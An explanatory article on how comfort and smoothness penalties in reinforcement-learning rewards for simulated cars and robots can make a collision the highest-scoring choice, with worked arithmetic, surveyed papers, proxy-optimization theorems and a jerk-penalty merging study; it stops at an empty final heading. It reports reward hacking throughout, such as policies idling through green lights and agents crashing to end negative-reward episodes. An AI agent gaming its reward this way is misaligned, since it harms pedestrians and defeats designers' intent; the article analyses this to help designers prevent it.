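# How comfort and smoothness rewards can make control agents unsafe

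## What are comfort and smoothness terms, and why are they in the reward?

Reinforcement learning trains control software by trial and error. The designer writes a rule that scores each moment of behaviour, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour with the highest total score. Engineers use this method, mostly in simulation, to train software that drives cars, moves the legs of walking robots and runs other machines. The score, called the reward, usually has several parts, or terms. One adds points for making progress and another subtracts points for crashing. Often a further term subtracts points for rough motion, such as hard braking, sudden changes of acceleration, or large and jittery motor commands. It is called a comfort term if the concern is how the ride feels to a passenger, and a smoothness term if the concern is the commands themselves, whether or not anyone is on board.

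Comfort and smoothness terms are mostly harmless. But avoiding a collision often takes the kind of motion they penalize, so if the reward terms are badly balanced, an agent can score higher by hitting something.

### A car that has to brake

In *Multi-Objective Autonomous Braking System Using Naturalistic Dataset*, Vasquez and Farooq (2019) trained a simulated car to brake for a pedestrian. The car starts 160 metres away at 40 km/h. The pedestrian's movements come from 2,463 recordings of real people crossing a virtual street in a headset, so the moment of stepping out varies from run to run. The *agent* is the software that controls the brake. At each time step it receives the pedestrian's relative position, speed and direction of gaze, along with the car's own speed, and picks a braking level between 0 and 1. The *policy*, here a neural network, is the learned rule for choosing the braking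 level from those observations.

An *episode* is one run of the scene. *Termination* is the end of the episode, after which the agent receives no further reward or penalty. The episode ends if the car comes within about 3 metres of the crossing pedestrian (which counts as an accident), the car passes before the pedestrian starts to cross, the pedestrian finishes crossing, or the car stops.

The *reward function* gives the agent a number at every step. With v for the car's speed, b for the braking level and j for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, it reads:

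rₜ = −0.1·vₜ (only in an accident) − 0.01·vₜ − 0.01·bₜ·abs(jₜ)

The first part of the reward is a safety penalty that grows with the car's speed. The second adds a small penalty for speed itself, because otherwise the car might learn to risk trying to get past before the pedestrian moves. The third, the comfort term, multiplies jerk by the braking level, so it penalizes a jolt most when the brake is fully on and not at all when the brake is off.

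Training pushes the policy towards the highest *return*, the sum of rewards over the episode. Later rewards usually count for a little less, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is the *discount factor*, 0.99 in this case. An accident at the starting speed lowers the reward by 1.11 at the step where it happens. It lowers the return calculated a hundred steps earlier by only about 0.41, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.37.

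The *true objective* is what the designers and the people affected want, which here is an unhurt pedestrian and an untroubled passenger. The formula is a *proxy reward* that stands in for it. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well on the proxy but is bad by the true objective. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes a mild case from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A popular reward formula gave the car full reward for standing still at a red light. Lights in CARLA stay red for a long time and green only briefly, and some policies learned to stay stopped through the green and wait for the next red. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policies still slowed down as they approached green lights.

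### The usual terms

The terms below are costs, so they enter the reward with a minus sign. Here a is acceleration, Δt is the length of a time step, δ is the steering angle, u is the list of commands the agent sends, and τ and ω are a motor's torque and rotational speed.

| Term | Cost at each step | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute acceleration | abs(aₜ) | The force on an occupant |
| Squared acceleration | aₜ² | The same force, with hard braking counted out of proportion |
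| Absolute jerk | abs(jₜ), where jₜ = (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)/Δt | How suddenly the force changes |
| Squared jerk | jₜ² | The same, with short spikes dominating |
| Steering change | (δₜ − δₜ₋₁)² | How fast the wheels swing from side to side |
| Action change | sum of (uₜ − uₜ₋₁)² | Chatter in the commands, whatever the body does |
| Torque | sum of τ² over the motors | Effort, and roughly the heat in an electric motor |
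| Energy | sum of abs(τ·ω) over the motors | Mechanical power |

Whether a comfort term penalises the absolute value or the square of acceleration affects how strongly it discourages hard braking. A car can stop from 40 km/h (11.1 m/s) by braking gently at a constant 2 m/s² for 5.6 seconds, or hard at a constant 8 m/s² for 1.4 seconds. Absolute acceleration added up over time is 11.1 for both stops, because it equals the speed lost. Discounting aside, penalising it therefore hardly discourages braking hard instead of gently. Squared acceleration adds up to 22 for the gentle stop and 89 for the hard one.

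Jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, behaves similarly. If the braking force rises once and falls once, absolute jerk adds up to twice the peak deceleration, however slowly the force builds. Squared jerk also depends on how fast the force changes. If deceleration rises steadily to 8 m/s² and later falls steadily to zero, total squared jerk is 128 when each change takes a second and 640 when each takes a fifth of a second.

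Researchers use the squared forms both to train policies and to evaluate finished ones. *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) scores each drive by the square root of summed squared acceleration, following ISO 2631, the international standard on human exposure to vibration, and does the same with jerk. But the standard was not written for swerves and emergency stops. *Open-Source Tool Based Framework for Automated Performance Evaluation of an AD Function* (2024) explains that the standard's comfort reference values assume eight hours of exposure.

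### Putting the parts together

Most driving rewards add the parts up, each with its own weight:

reward = (w₁ × progress) − (w₂ × roughness) − (w₃ × collision)

A concrete example comes from Jaeger and colleagues, who rebuilt the reward of an earlier driving agent, Think2Drive, to compare it with their own. At each step the car receives

r = 1·speed + 1·travel + 2·deviation + 0.5·steer

The speed part is 1 when the car drives at a target speed, and it drops by 1 for every 7.5 m/s the car is away from that target. The target falls towards zero as the car approaches another vehicle, a red light or a stop sign. Travel is the distance covered in metres, deviation is the distance from the planned route divided by −8, and steer, the smoothness term, is a steering penalty. A collision ends the episode and sets the reward to −1 minus the car's speed in metres per second. Hitting something at 10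 m/s therefore scores −11, and the car also loses any reward it could have collected on the rest of the route.

The designer has to choose the weights, because physics doesn't determine them. The weights set how many metres of progress offset one unit of steering penalty, and how many units of steering penalty count as much as a crash. Designers usually try different values until the driving looks right.

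### Why designers add them

The most obvious reason to reward smoothness is that abrupt motion is uncomfortable for passengers. *A Nonlinear Constrained Optimization Framework for Comfortable and Customizable Motion Planning* (2013) reviews older studies showing that discomfort rises with acceleration, which increases the force on the body, and with jerk. Engineers were limiting jerk in lifts, trains and roads long before neural networks were trained to drive. Abrupt or sustained acceleration can also cause motion sickness. Vasquez and Farooq add a social reason: people will not accept a self-driving car that brakes jerkily, and a pedestrian in front of it may interpret the jerkiness as danger. Their comfort term halved the negative effect on passengers while the car still braked safely, so a comfort term need not make a car less safe.

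Another reason for smoothness terms is that learned controllers can drive jerkily without them. If the reward covers only progress and collisions, a steady drive and a jerky one get the same score when both cover the same ground without a collision. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) studied policies in PufferDrive, a fast simulator in which each step lasts a tenth of a second and the car can go from full braking to full throttle within one step. Going from braking at 4 m/s² to accelerating at 2 m/s² in that time is a jerk of 60 m/s³, far more than any human driver produces. The policies learned to avoid collisions by combining sharp braking and hard steering at the last second. Their safety scores looked good partly because the simulator allowed manoeuvres that no occupant would accept.

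Some of the jerkiness comes from the learning method. The network that Jaeger and colleagues trained outputs a probability distribution over the range from full brake to full throttle, and in its original form that distribution can peak at both ends. They restricted it to a single peak. The average driving score ignores comfort, so it stayed at 41 and didn't show whether the ride had improved.

Smoothness also matters for machines without passengers. An electric motor's heating rises roughly with the square of its torque, gears wear when the load keeps reversing, and wasted movement drains the battery. Simulated motors also tend to respond instantly and exactly, while real ones lag. A policy that balances a simulated robot by rapidly reversing its commands can make the real one shake until it falls or breaks something. In such cases the smoothness term may be pure *reward shaping*, extra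 reward that guides learning without measuring an outcome anyone wants, whereas for a bus passenger comfort is arguably part of the true objective.

Even rewards designed for safety can include comfort. In *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2022) designed a separate controller that steps in to prevent accidents, and its reward still trades passenger comfort and journey time against safety. Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out a general drawback of any comfort penalty, which is that an adjustable weight balances comfort against progress, so rough manoeuvres become rarer but are not ruled out.

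### How common they are

Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, surveyed about 100 papers that use CARLA and listed which reward terms each one uses. Counting their entries gives 72 papers with a collision penalty and 59 with a term for keeping to a desired speed. A steering penalty appears in 21, a penalty or reward for braking in 5, and jerk, the quantity most closely tied to comfort, in only 4. Some papers use more than one of these, so 28 have at least one comfort term. The true figure is a little higher, because the review lists a few unusual terms, such as a penalty on throttle jitter, under "others".

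Of those 28 papers, 25 also have a collision penalty. The other three have none in the list, although two of them end the episode when the car hits something. Across the survey, 58 papers end the episode at a collision, and 11 end it when the car stays still for too long.

### What counts as uncomfortable

A penalty on squared jerk has no threshold, but many evaluations need one. The limits driving researchers most often borrow come from nuPlan (2023), a benchmark for self-driving planners built on more than 1,300 hours of recorded driving in four cities. nuPlan based these limits on the trajectories of expert drivers. Acceleration along the road must stay between −4.05 and 2.40 m/s², and jerk along the road within ±4.13 m/s³. Sideways acceleration can be at most 4.89 m/s² and total jerk at most 8.37 m/s³. Two more limits apply to how fast the car turns. A drive passes if it stays within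 all of these limits throughout and fails otherwise.

Other papers set different limits. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) puts comfortable jerk at no more than 0.9 m/s³, less than a quarter of nuPlan's figure. *Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* (2021) classifies jerk as comfortable up to 1 m/s³, acceptable up to 2, and unsafe beyond that, a category that would include most emergency braking. The 2024 evaluation framework allows jerk up to 5 m/s³ and deceleration up to 3.5 m/s². *StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tightens its comfort limits by 20% for cautious drivers and loosens them by 20% for aggressive ones. Loosening nuPlan's braking limit by 20% would raise it to only 4.86 m/s².

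Everyday driving rarely exceeds such limits. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) reports 410 failures in 291,504 evaluations (0.14%) of a similar pass-or-fail check, though one of the check's six tests could never fail because of how the simulator models motion.

In an emergency, a car with good tyres on a dry road can brake at about 7 to 9 m/s², roughly twice what nuPlan allows, and a driver who reaches 8 m/s² in 0.3 seconds produces a jerk of about 27 m/s³. A proper emergency stop therefore always counts as uncomfortable. nuPlan's overall score rightly gives avoiding collisions priority over comfort. *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reports that failing the comfort check removes at most an eighth of the score for a scene, while an at-fault collision with a vehicle or a person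 reduces it to zero. Because the comfort check is pass or fail, it penalises braking at 8 m/s² no more than braking at 5, whereas a squared penalty would increase with harder braking.

From 50 km/h, a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in about 12 metres once the brakes engage. If it keeps to nuPlan's comfort limits, it needs almost a second to build up to 4.05 m/s² and at least 30 metres to stop. A pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead is safe only if the car brakes harder than those limits allow or steers around the pedestrian.

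## When does a reward for gentle motion make a collision the best choice?

A comfort term makes a collision the best choice when the agent would lose more reward by avoiding the collision than by having it. For simple scenes, a few lines of arithmetic are enough to calculate both losses. The calculation depends only on the reward, so it holds even for an agent that has learned perfectly, and more training won't fix any problem it reveals.

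### What a stop costs

Take a car moving at speed v with an obstacle a distance d ahead. To stop in that distance at constant deceleration, the car must brake at a = v²/(2d), and the stop lasts 2d/v seconds. If the comfort term subtracts w·a² for every second of braking, the whole stop costs

w · a² · (2d/v) = w·v³/(2d)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with 40 metres in which to stop, the car has to brake at 5 m/s², and the penalty for the stop is 100w. With 25 metres, it has to brake at 8 m/s², about as hard as good tyres allow, and the penalty is 160w. The penalty is therefore largest when braking is most urgent.

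Other comfort terms behave differently. The table gives the total for each stop before the weight.

| Speed and distance | Braking needed | Squared acceleration, v³/(2d) | Absolute acceleration, v | Absolute jerk, v²/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s, 10 m | 5 m/s² | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 m/s, 40 m | 5 m/s² | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 m/s, 25 m | 8 m/s² | 160 | 20 | 16 |
| 30 m/s, 90 m | 5 m/s² | 150 | 30 | 10 |

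For a stop from a given speed, a penalty on absolute acceleration totals the same at any stopping distance, and a penalty on absolute jerk rises only in proportion to the deceleration needed. A penalty on squared jerk rises fastest. If deceleration takes τ seconds to build to a peak of a and τ seconds to release, the total penalty is roughly 2a²/τ, which grows with the fourth power of speed when the stopping distance is fixed.

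Under a squared-acceleration penalty, the stop with the smallest total penalty brakes hardest at the start and eases off steadily. Its penalty is 4w·v³/(9d), about 11% less than for constant deceleration. The time step matters more, because many rewards subtract w·a² at every step instead of every second, and at ten steps a second the same weight then counts ten times as much.

The comfort term also usefully encourages early and gentle braking when the car detects the obstacle in time. Under the formula, a stop from 20 m/s that begins 200 metres away incurs a penalty of only 20w.

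### How large the collision penalty has to be

The alternative to braking is to coast into the obstacle. If the reward has no collision penalty and the episode continues after contact, coasting scores 0 and stopping scores −w·v³/(2d), where w is the comfort weight. Coasting therefore scores higher for every positive w, and reducing w only narrows the gap.

This assumes that the comfort term ignores the impact itself. If a wall brings the car from 20 m/s to rest in a tenth of a second, the deceleration is 200 m/s², and at w = 0.01 a squared penalty would subtract 40, compared with 1 for a stop in 40 metres. But many simulations leave out the impact because the episode ends at contact or the obstacle has no physical body. And a 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 20 m/s loses only about 1 m/s, so even a comfort term that included the impact would subtract only about 0.1.

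Now let a collision cost C, and let p be the probability of a collision if the car doesn't brake. Assume that braking prevents it for certain. Braking pays only if

p · C > K

where K is everything that braking costs. With w = 0.01, the stop from 20 m/s in 40 metres has a comfort cost of 1. If the collision is certain, C must exceed 1. If its probability is 0.1, C must exceed 10. Discounting hardly changes these figures, since the braking lasts 4 seconds and the impact would come after 2, right in the middle.

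The threshold of 10 applies to a car that has to decide now, but often the car can wait. Suppose it can detect at 25 metres whether the pedestrian is going to step out. Braking there incurs a penalty of 1.6, but is needed only one time in ten, so the expected penalty for waiting is 0.16, against 1 for braking at 40 metres. With any C above 1.6, the best policy is to continue at full speed and brake as hard as the tyres allow if the pedestrian steps out. So a collision penalty large enough to prevent collisions in the simulator can still produce late, hard braking, with no margin for a wet road or a slow sensor.

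Stopping also reduces the progress reward. Suppose the agent gets 0.01 per metre and the episode has a fixed duration. Compared with a car that never slows, the stopping car loses 40 metres while it brakes, 100 metres during a 5-second wait and another 100 while it returns to 20 m/s at 2 m/s². It therefore loses 2.4 in progress reward, plus 0.4 in comfort reward for speeding up again. This raises K from 1 to 3.8, so for stopping to be the better choice, C must exceed 3.8 if the collision is certain, or 38 if its probability is one in ten. In this example the progress term discourages braking more than the comfort term does.

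A reward for progress can make a collision the best choice even without a reward for gentle motion. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a simulated car receives 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision, and the episode continues after a crash. If the car can reach its goal in time only by hitting something once, doing so earns a total of 0.25, compared with 0 for stopping.

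Some designers set C far above every other term in the reward to avoid the problem. In *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a small car that has to get out of a dead end loses 100 for a minor collision and 500 for a crash, while its movement rewards are small at each step. But those rewards add up, so the number of steps matters as much as the size of the penalty. A car moving straight towards the exit at 1 m/s gets 2 per step, so 50 steps offset one minor collision.

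Raising the collision penalty past the threshold doesn't ensure clearance from the obstacle either. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars that it could not sense. With a penalty of 0.2 for each step inside a pillar and no extra reward term for keeping clear, the arm passed on average 9.6 mm from the nearest pillar. Raising the penalty to 5 left the gap almost unchanged at 9.9 mm. A penalty of 10 widened it to 17.3 mm, but the gap varied between training runs. When Hao increased the pillars' radius from 30 mm to 40 mm, the share of collision-free reaches fell from 90% to 56% even with the penalty of 10. A collision penalty is the same whether the arm passes 1 mm or 50 mm from a pillar, so any penalty on time or effort moves the best path closer to the surface.

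### Hitting the obstacle more slowly

Many rewards make the collision penalty grow with impact speed, which seems sensible because faster impacts do more harm. It creates an option between stopping and coasting, which is to brake a little and hit the obstacle anyway. Slowing from v to an impact speed u over the distance d has a comfort cost of

w · (v − u)² · (v + u)/(2d)

Let the collision penalty be k·u, with v = 20 m/s, d = 40 m and w = 0.01 as before. If k is 0.05, stopping and coasting into the obstacle each incur a penalty of 1. Braking lightly to 13.3 m/s and then hitting the obstacle incurs about 0.19 for the braking and 0.67 for the collision, or 0.85 in total when the unrounded values are added. A designer who compared only stopping and coasting would think the collision penalty was just about large enough, but the best-scoring policy hits the obstacle at 48 km/h.

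For stopping to be the best choice, k must be at least 5w·v²/(8d), which is 0.0625 in this scene. If k stays at 0.05, adding a fixed penalty of 0.15 for any contact is also enough.

### When a crash ends the episode

So far the episode has carried on after a collision. In many driving simulators the collision ends it, and termination cancels every later reward and every later penalty. Let V be the expected return from carrying on. A crash scores −C, so crashing on purpose is the best choice when

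V < −C

Comfort and smoothness terms are penalties, so they lower V, the return the agent expects if it keeps driving. Suppose a car in stop-and-go traffic gets 0.01 a step for progress and loses 0.03 a step for changing speed, a net loss of 0.02. With 500 steps left, V is −10, so crashing gives a higher return if the crash penalty C is below 10. Discounting reduces the problem, because with a discount factor of 0.99 the same 500 steps are worth only about −2.

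*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this result for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment behaves. For this agent, the end of its existence is equivalent to a state where the reward is 0 forever. If all rewards are negative, the agent therefore takes an action that is certain to end its existence immediately, if one is available. If all rewards are non-negative, it avoids such actions as long as some alternative has a value above zero.

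Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in a task of fixed length, because every policy gains the same amount. If episodes can end early, a positive constant favours policies that last longer. In the traffic example, adding 0.03 to each step raises V from −10 to +5 and removes the reason to crash, even though the designer's view of traffic, comfort and collisions hasn't changed. If the constant is too large, it rewards the agent for prolonging the episode.

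The Farama Foundation's *Rewards*, a documentation page for the driving simulator highway-env, explains that most of the simulator's environments forbid negative rewards because an agent might otherwise cause a collision to end the episode early. This means that adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when a collision ends the episode, although the same page justifies moving rewards into the range from 0 to 1 by saying that a shift leaves the best policy unchanged. The simulator's parking task does allow negative rewards. Its reward is the negative of the distance to the parking space, minus a collision penalty.

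In *SceneFactory* (2026), a simulated car receives 45 for reaching its goal, loses 6 for a collision that ends its run, and incurs an idling penalty with a weight of 0.05. Runs last up to 1,500 steps, at 30 steps a second. If a stuck car loses the full 0.05 at each step, the penalty for waiting 120 steps, or 4 seconds, equals the penalty for a collision. A car that expects to wait 10 seconds would lose 15. Waiting is still better than crashing if the car then has more than a 20% chance of reaching its goal, because at 20% the expected total is 0.2 × 45 − 15 = −6, the same as for a collision. These figures ignore discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total idling penalty can never exceed 5, so a collision is never the better choice. Determining whether this reward has the flaw therefore requires knowing the discount factor as well as the weights.

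When every available option ends the episode, the agent's best choice is the one with the smallest penalty. *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) describes a driving reward in which the penalty is 1 plus the car's speed in metres per second for a collision, 10 for taking too long to make progress, and between 20 and 25 for straying more than 3.5 metres to the side. Each of these ends the episode. A car stuck behind an obstacle loses 10 if it waits until time runs out, but only 2 if it rolls into the obstacle at 1 m/s. A car that swerves more than 3.5 metres to miss something loses at least 20, but it loses 16 if it drives into it at 15 m/s.

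Negative rewards are dangerous mainly when a crash is the quickest way to end the episode. The ending with the smallest total penalty can also be a safe one. Every term in Vasquez and Farooq's braking reward is negative, but the episode also ends when the car stops, so stopping early reduces the total speed penalty. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) deliberately uses negative rewards for a landing task, because an episode there usually ends with a successful landing.

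Hao's robot arm shows that training can lead to collisions even when the best policy is safe. In early trials Hao ended the episode at each collision, and policies trained without the extra term collapsed to colliding every time. Hao describes this as a failure to learn, and the weights Hao eventually used support this explanation. An arm 0.25 metres from its goal loses 0.30 a step, so one that wanders for the full 100 steps loses 30, or 19 with Hao's discount factor of 0.99. A policy that had learned the way could reach the goal in about ten steps, lose roughly 3 at most and collect the bonus of 5, so the reward ranks reaching the goal above crashing. But crashing, at 0.2, still ranks far above the aimless wandering of an untrained arm, so early in training a crash increases the total reward.

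### When losing the future is penalty enough

The same mechanism can also protect against crashes. If carrying on is worth a lot, a crash that ends the episode throws that value away, and the loss works as an implicit safety penalty. A car that brakes pays K and keeps V. A car that doesn't brake keeps V with probability 1 − p and loses C with probability p. Braking is therefore better when

p · (C + V) > K

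This covers both kinds of episode: V drops out of the condition if the episode continues after a crash.

Suppose a stop has a comfort penalty of 1 and avoids a one-in-ten risk of collision. If each of the 500 remaining steps earns a reward of 0.05, V is 25 and p·V is 2.5. This exceeds the comfort penalty, so the car brakes even with no collision penalty. A reward without an explicit safety penalty can therefore still produce careful driving. In the stop-and-go traffic example, where V is −10, the car brakes only if the collision penalty C exceeds 20.

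An implicit penalty has weaknesses that an explicit one doesn't share:

- It fades. With 20 steps left at 0.05 each, V is only 1, and C has to exceed 9. An agent that relied on V alone would brake for a pedestrian at the start of a route and not at the end.
- Discounting caps it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the 25 shrinks to about 5, which is no longer enough.
- It is the same for a scratch as for a fatal crash, since both end the episode.
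- It is smallest when the car is stuck or in trouble, because carrying on is then worth least.

Some researchers use implicit penalties deliberately. *CaT* (2024), short for constraints as terminations, trains walking robots with limits on how they may move. Breaking a limit sets a probability δ that all future reward stops, so the robot scores best by staying within its limits, even without a separate penalty for breaking them.

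A smoothness penalty can undermine this method. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that δ shrinks penalties by the same factor as rewards. Violent movements are the most likely to break a limit, and smoothness terms also penalise them most. Suppose a violent step earns 1 for the task and loses 3 for roughness, a total of −2. If the step breaks a hard limit, δ approaches 1 and the −2 shrinks to almost nothing, so the robot escapes the penalty for roughness by breaking the limit. The paper fixes this by making every reward term non-negative. The robot earns a bounded bonus for smooth motion and loses nothing for rough motion, so a violation can only reduce its reward.

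### Leaving safety out altogether

Coasting into an obstacle is one instance of a more general problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a robot that has to move a box across a room. If a vase is in the way and the reward concerns only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. An objective that covers only one aspect of the world gives no weight to the rest, so even a tiny gain on the task can justify a great deal of damage. Similarly, in the stopping example, any positive comfort weight is enough to make the collision the best choice. Amodei and colleagues class this problem as a fault in the objective that would remain even with perfect learning and infinite data, and they treat accidents caused by poor training separately.

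*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about cars. Its list of what matters in driving includes progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car, so it is easy to leave something out.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper about language models, writes the true reward as the training reward plus a missing part. It proves that a policy that is optimal for the training reward is strictly suboptimal for the true one. This may not always hold in driving, because if the future reward from continuing to drive already makes the car brake, the omission may make no difference. A suboptimal policy is also not necessarily harmful.

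Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove something stronger under stricter assumptions. In their model a person gives a robot an incomplete objective and lets it run. They assume the following:

- The state of the world is a list of attributes. More of each is better, and each has a lower bound.
- A state s is possible only if F(s) ≤ 0. The function F is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so raising one attribute always uses up room that another could have had.
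- The person's true utility is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
- The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes, and it omits at least one.
- The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, and eventually brings the proxy as high as it can go.

Their first theorem states that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound. If an omitted attribute were still above that bound, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed room to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the process could not have settled there.

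That alone need not be harmful, since the gains might outweigh the losses. The main theorem therefore adds a condition. For every utility level u, the states that satisfy F(s) ≤ 0 and have utility of at least u must form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad. If the condition holds, then for any level u and any incomplete proxy, the robot eventually drives true utility to u or below, provided that the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, the guarantee fails too. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for the condition to hold. As an attribute increases, each further unit adds less utility relative to the room it takes up under the constraint F(s) ≤ 0.

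### How much of the theorem holds in driving

Suppose the attributes are progress, gentleness and safety, and the reward omits safety. The assumption that every attribute trades off against the others holds in an emergency, where staying safe reduces gentleness by v³/(2d). It fails on an empty road, where a steady speed is good for all three. A car rewarded for progress and gentleness gains no reward from a collision there, so the first theorem's conclusion that the car ends up as unsafe as possible doesn't follow. The assumption also fails wherever a crash ends progress. Lowering safety then reduces progress, which the reward does count, so the implicit penalty applies again.

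The assumption that utility is strictly increasing is also doubtful. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, called it unjustified. It seems too strong for driving, because beyond some point passengers can't feel a smoother ride, and another ten metres of clearance from a parked car makes nobody safer. The stopping example doesn't need this assumption, because it only requires a reward that penalizes braking.

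In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth criticizes the compactness condition because it rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value. A lowest value seems natural for a single drive, because there is a limit to how bad one crash can be. The theorem also guarantees harm only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, which a lower bound may prevent. For instance, if a simulated car can't go faster than walking pace, leaving collisions out of the reward does limited damage.

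Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which suits driving better. It requires that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and that every possible state in which that attribute is at its minimum is worse than the starting state. A car that hasn't crashed easily meets this condition, because no amount of smoothness makes up for the worst possible crash. Together with the first theorem, Actual Balance implies that optimising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they began. But this result still relies on the first theorem's trade-offs, so in driving it applies to emergencies and not to the whole journey.

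The model also leaves out probabilities and speed. It describes the end point of optimisation, but a real policy stops training before that point, perhaps before it has learned that coasting gives a higher reward.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that almost any fixed objective based on outcomes leads highly capable agents to catastrophe, because a safe one would have to contain a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. They add that most known reward hacking is benign and that designers can usually patch a particular fault once they have seen it. A missing collision penalty can be patched in this way. Their model fits driving badly in one respect, because it treats random or simple behaviour as safe and competence as the source of danger. When a car is already moving at 20 m/s towards a pedestrian, the simplest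 behaviour, doing nothing, is dangerous.

### A penalty that is present but too small

Most driving rewards include collisions, so the theorem on omitted attributes doesn't apply to them directly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study the case that does apply, where the agent's objective increases with every attribute people care about but may trade them off at the wrong rates. They assume the set of possible outcomes is bounded, which is reasonable for a car with limited speed and brakes.

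Cross and colleagues' result depends on the Pareto front, the set of outcomes that can't improve on one attribute without getting worse on another. For any level of true value below the best possible, there is an objective that drives true value to that level or lower if and only if some outcome on the front is that bad. They illustrate this with an agent that runs a restaurant and balances the number of meals against customer satisfaction. Every point along that trade-off is the best outcome for some objective that rewards both, including the point where satisfaction is zero.

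Suppose actions in the stopping scene are scored on gentleness and low impact speed. Coasting into the obstacle at full speed is then on the Pareto front, because no other action is as gentle. Some weighting of comfort against collisions therefore makes coasting the best choice, even though the objective counts both. Speeding up before the collision is not on the front, because it is rougher than coasting and hits the obstacle faster, so wrong weights alone can't produce it.

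Cross and colleagues prove only that such objectives exist and leave open how likely a designer is to end up with one. These objectives are easy to find for the stop from 20 m/s in 40 metres, with w = 0.01, a fixed penalty for contact and an episode that continues afterwards. Any collision penalty below 1 produces one when the collision is certain, as does any penalty below 10 when the risk is one in ten and the car must act before it has more information.

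## What happens to crashes as the penalty on jerk is raised?

The earliest systematic test seems to be *Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), in which Lin, McPhee and Azad trained a simulated car to merge onto a highway under a series of jerk weights and counted collisions at each one. They knew of no earlier study that measured how much a jerk penalty reduces safety. A small penalty made the ride much smoother without causing any collisions. Larger penalties led to collisions, which became more frequent as the weight rose. It is harder to tell whether accepting those collisions maximized the reward, because a badly trained policy could produce much the same result.

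### Merging onto a highway

The car merges from a ramp into a single main lane at a fixed point. The policy controls the car from 100 metres before that point, where its speed is 22 to 27 m/s, until 100 metres after. Traffic on the main road moves at about 29 m/s, with gaps that vary from run to run. Ten times a second, the policy receives the merging car's position, speed and acceleration, and the positions and speeds of the two cars ahead of it and the two behind. It then chooses an acceleration between −4.5 and 2.6 m/s², which takes effect immediately. The main-road cars can brake to make room, and in an emergency they brake at 9 m/s², twice the merging car's limit.

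The reward has these parts:

| When | Reward |
|---|---|
| The car gets 100 metres past the merge point | +1, episode ends |
| It comes within 2.5 metres of another car (a collision) | −1, episode ends |
| It stops | −0.5, episode ends |
| Each step after the merge point | −0.015 × (how far it is from the middle of its gap, from 0 to 1, plus its speed difference from its neighbours ÷ 5 m/s) |
| Each step in which the car behind brakes | −0.015 × (that car's deceleration ÷ 4.5 m/s²) |
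| Every step | −w × (absolute jerk ÷ 3 m/s³) |

Lin and colleagues varied only the jerk weight w, from 0 to 0.015. Their algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), trains one neural network to pick the acceleration and another to estimate the resulting return. Training gradually shifts the first network towards accelerations with higher estimates. For each weight, they trained an agent for 1.5 million steps and then tested it for another 1.5 million, or about 19,000 merges.

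Without a jerk penalty, average jerk was 5.68 m/s³ and there were no collisions. At a penalty weight of 0.00075, jerk fell by 73% to 1.52 m/s³, still without collisions. Above that weight, collisions began to occur and increased, while jerk fell only a little further.

The penalty had a large effect even though its weight was small. A typical merge lasts about 79 steps, so at a weight of 0.00075 the jerkier ride would lose about 0.11 in total and the smoother one about 0.03, compared with the 1 earned for a successful merge. Without the penalty, a steady acceleration and a flickering one score almost the same if they take the car to the same place, so even a small penalty can be enough to favour the steady one.

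Average jerk can also fall because the car spends more time stationary, when it has no jerk. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring jerk only while the car moves faster than 0.5 m/s. Lin and colleagues set no minimum speed, but their car stopped only a few times in testing, so the drop in jerk probably reflects smoother driving.

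Lin and colleagues describe two merges that began from nearly the same position, with the merging car slightly ahead of a main-road car and moving slightly slower. With a jerk weight of 0.00075, the merging car slowed down a lot, let the other car pass and merged behind it. With a weight of 0.015, it slowed down too little and ran into the back of the other car, which had still got ahead. They think the heavy jerk penalty probably made the braking too weak to avoid the collision.

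### Was colliding the best choice?

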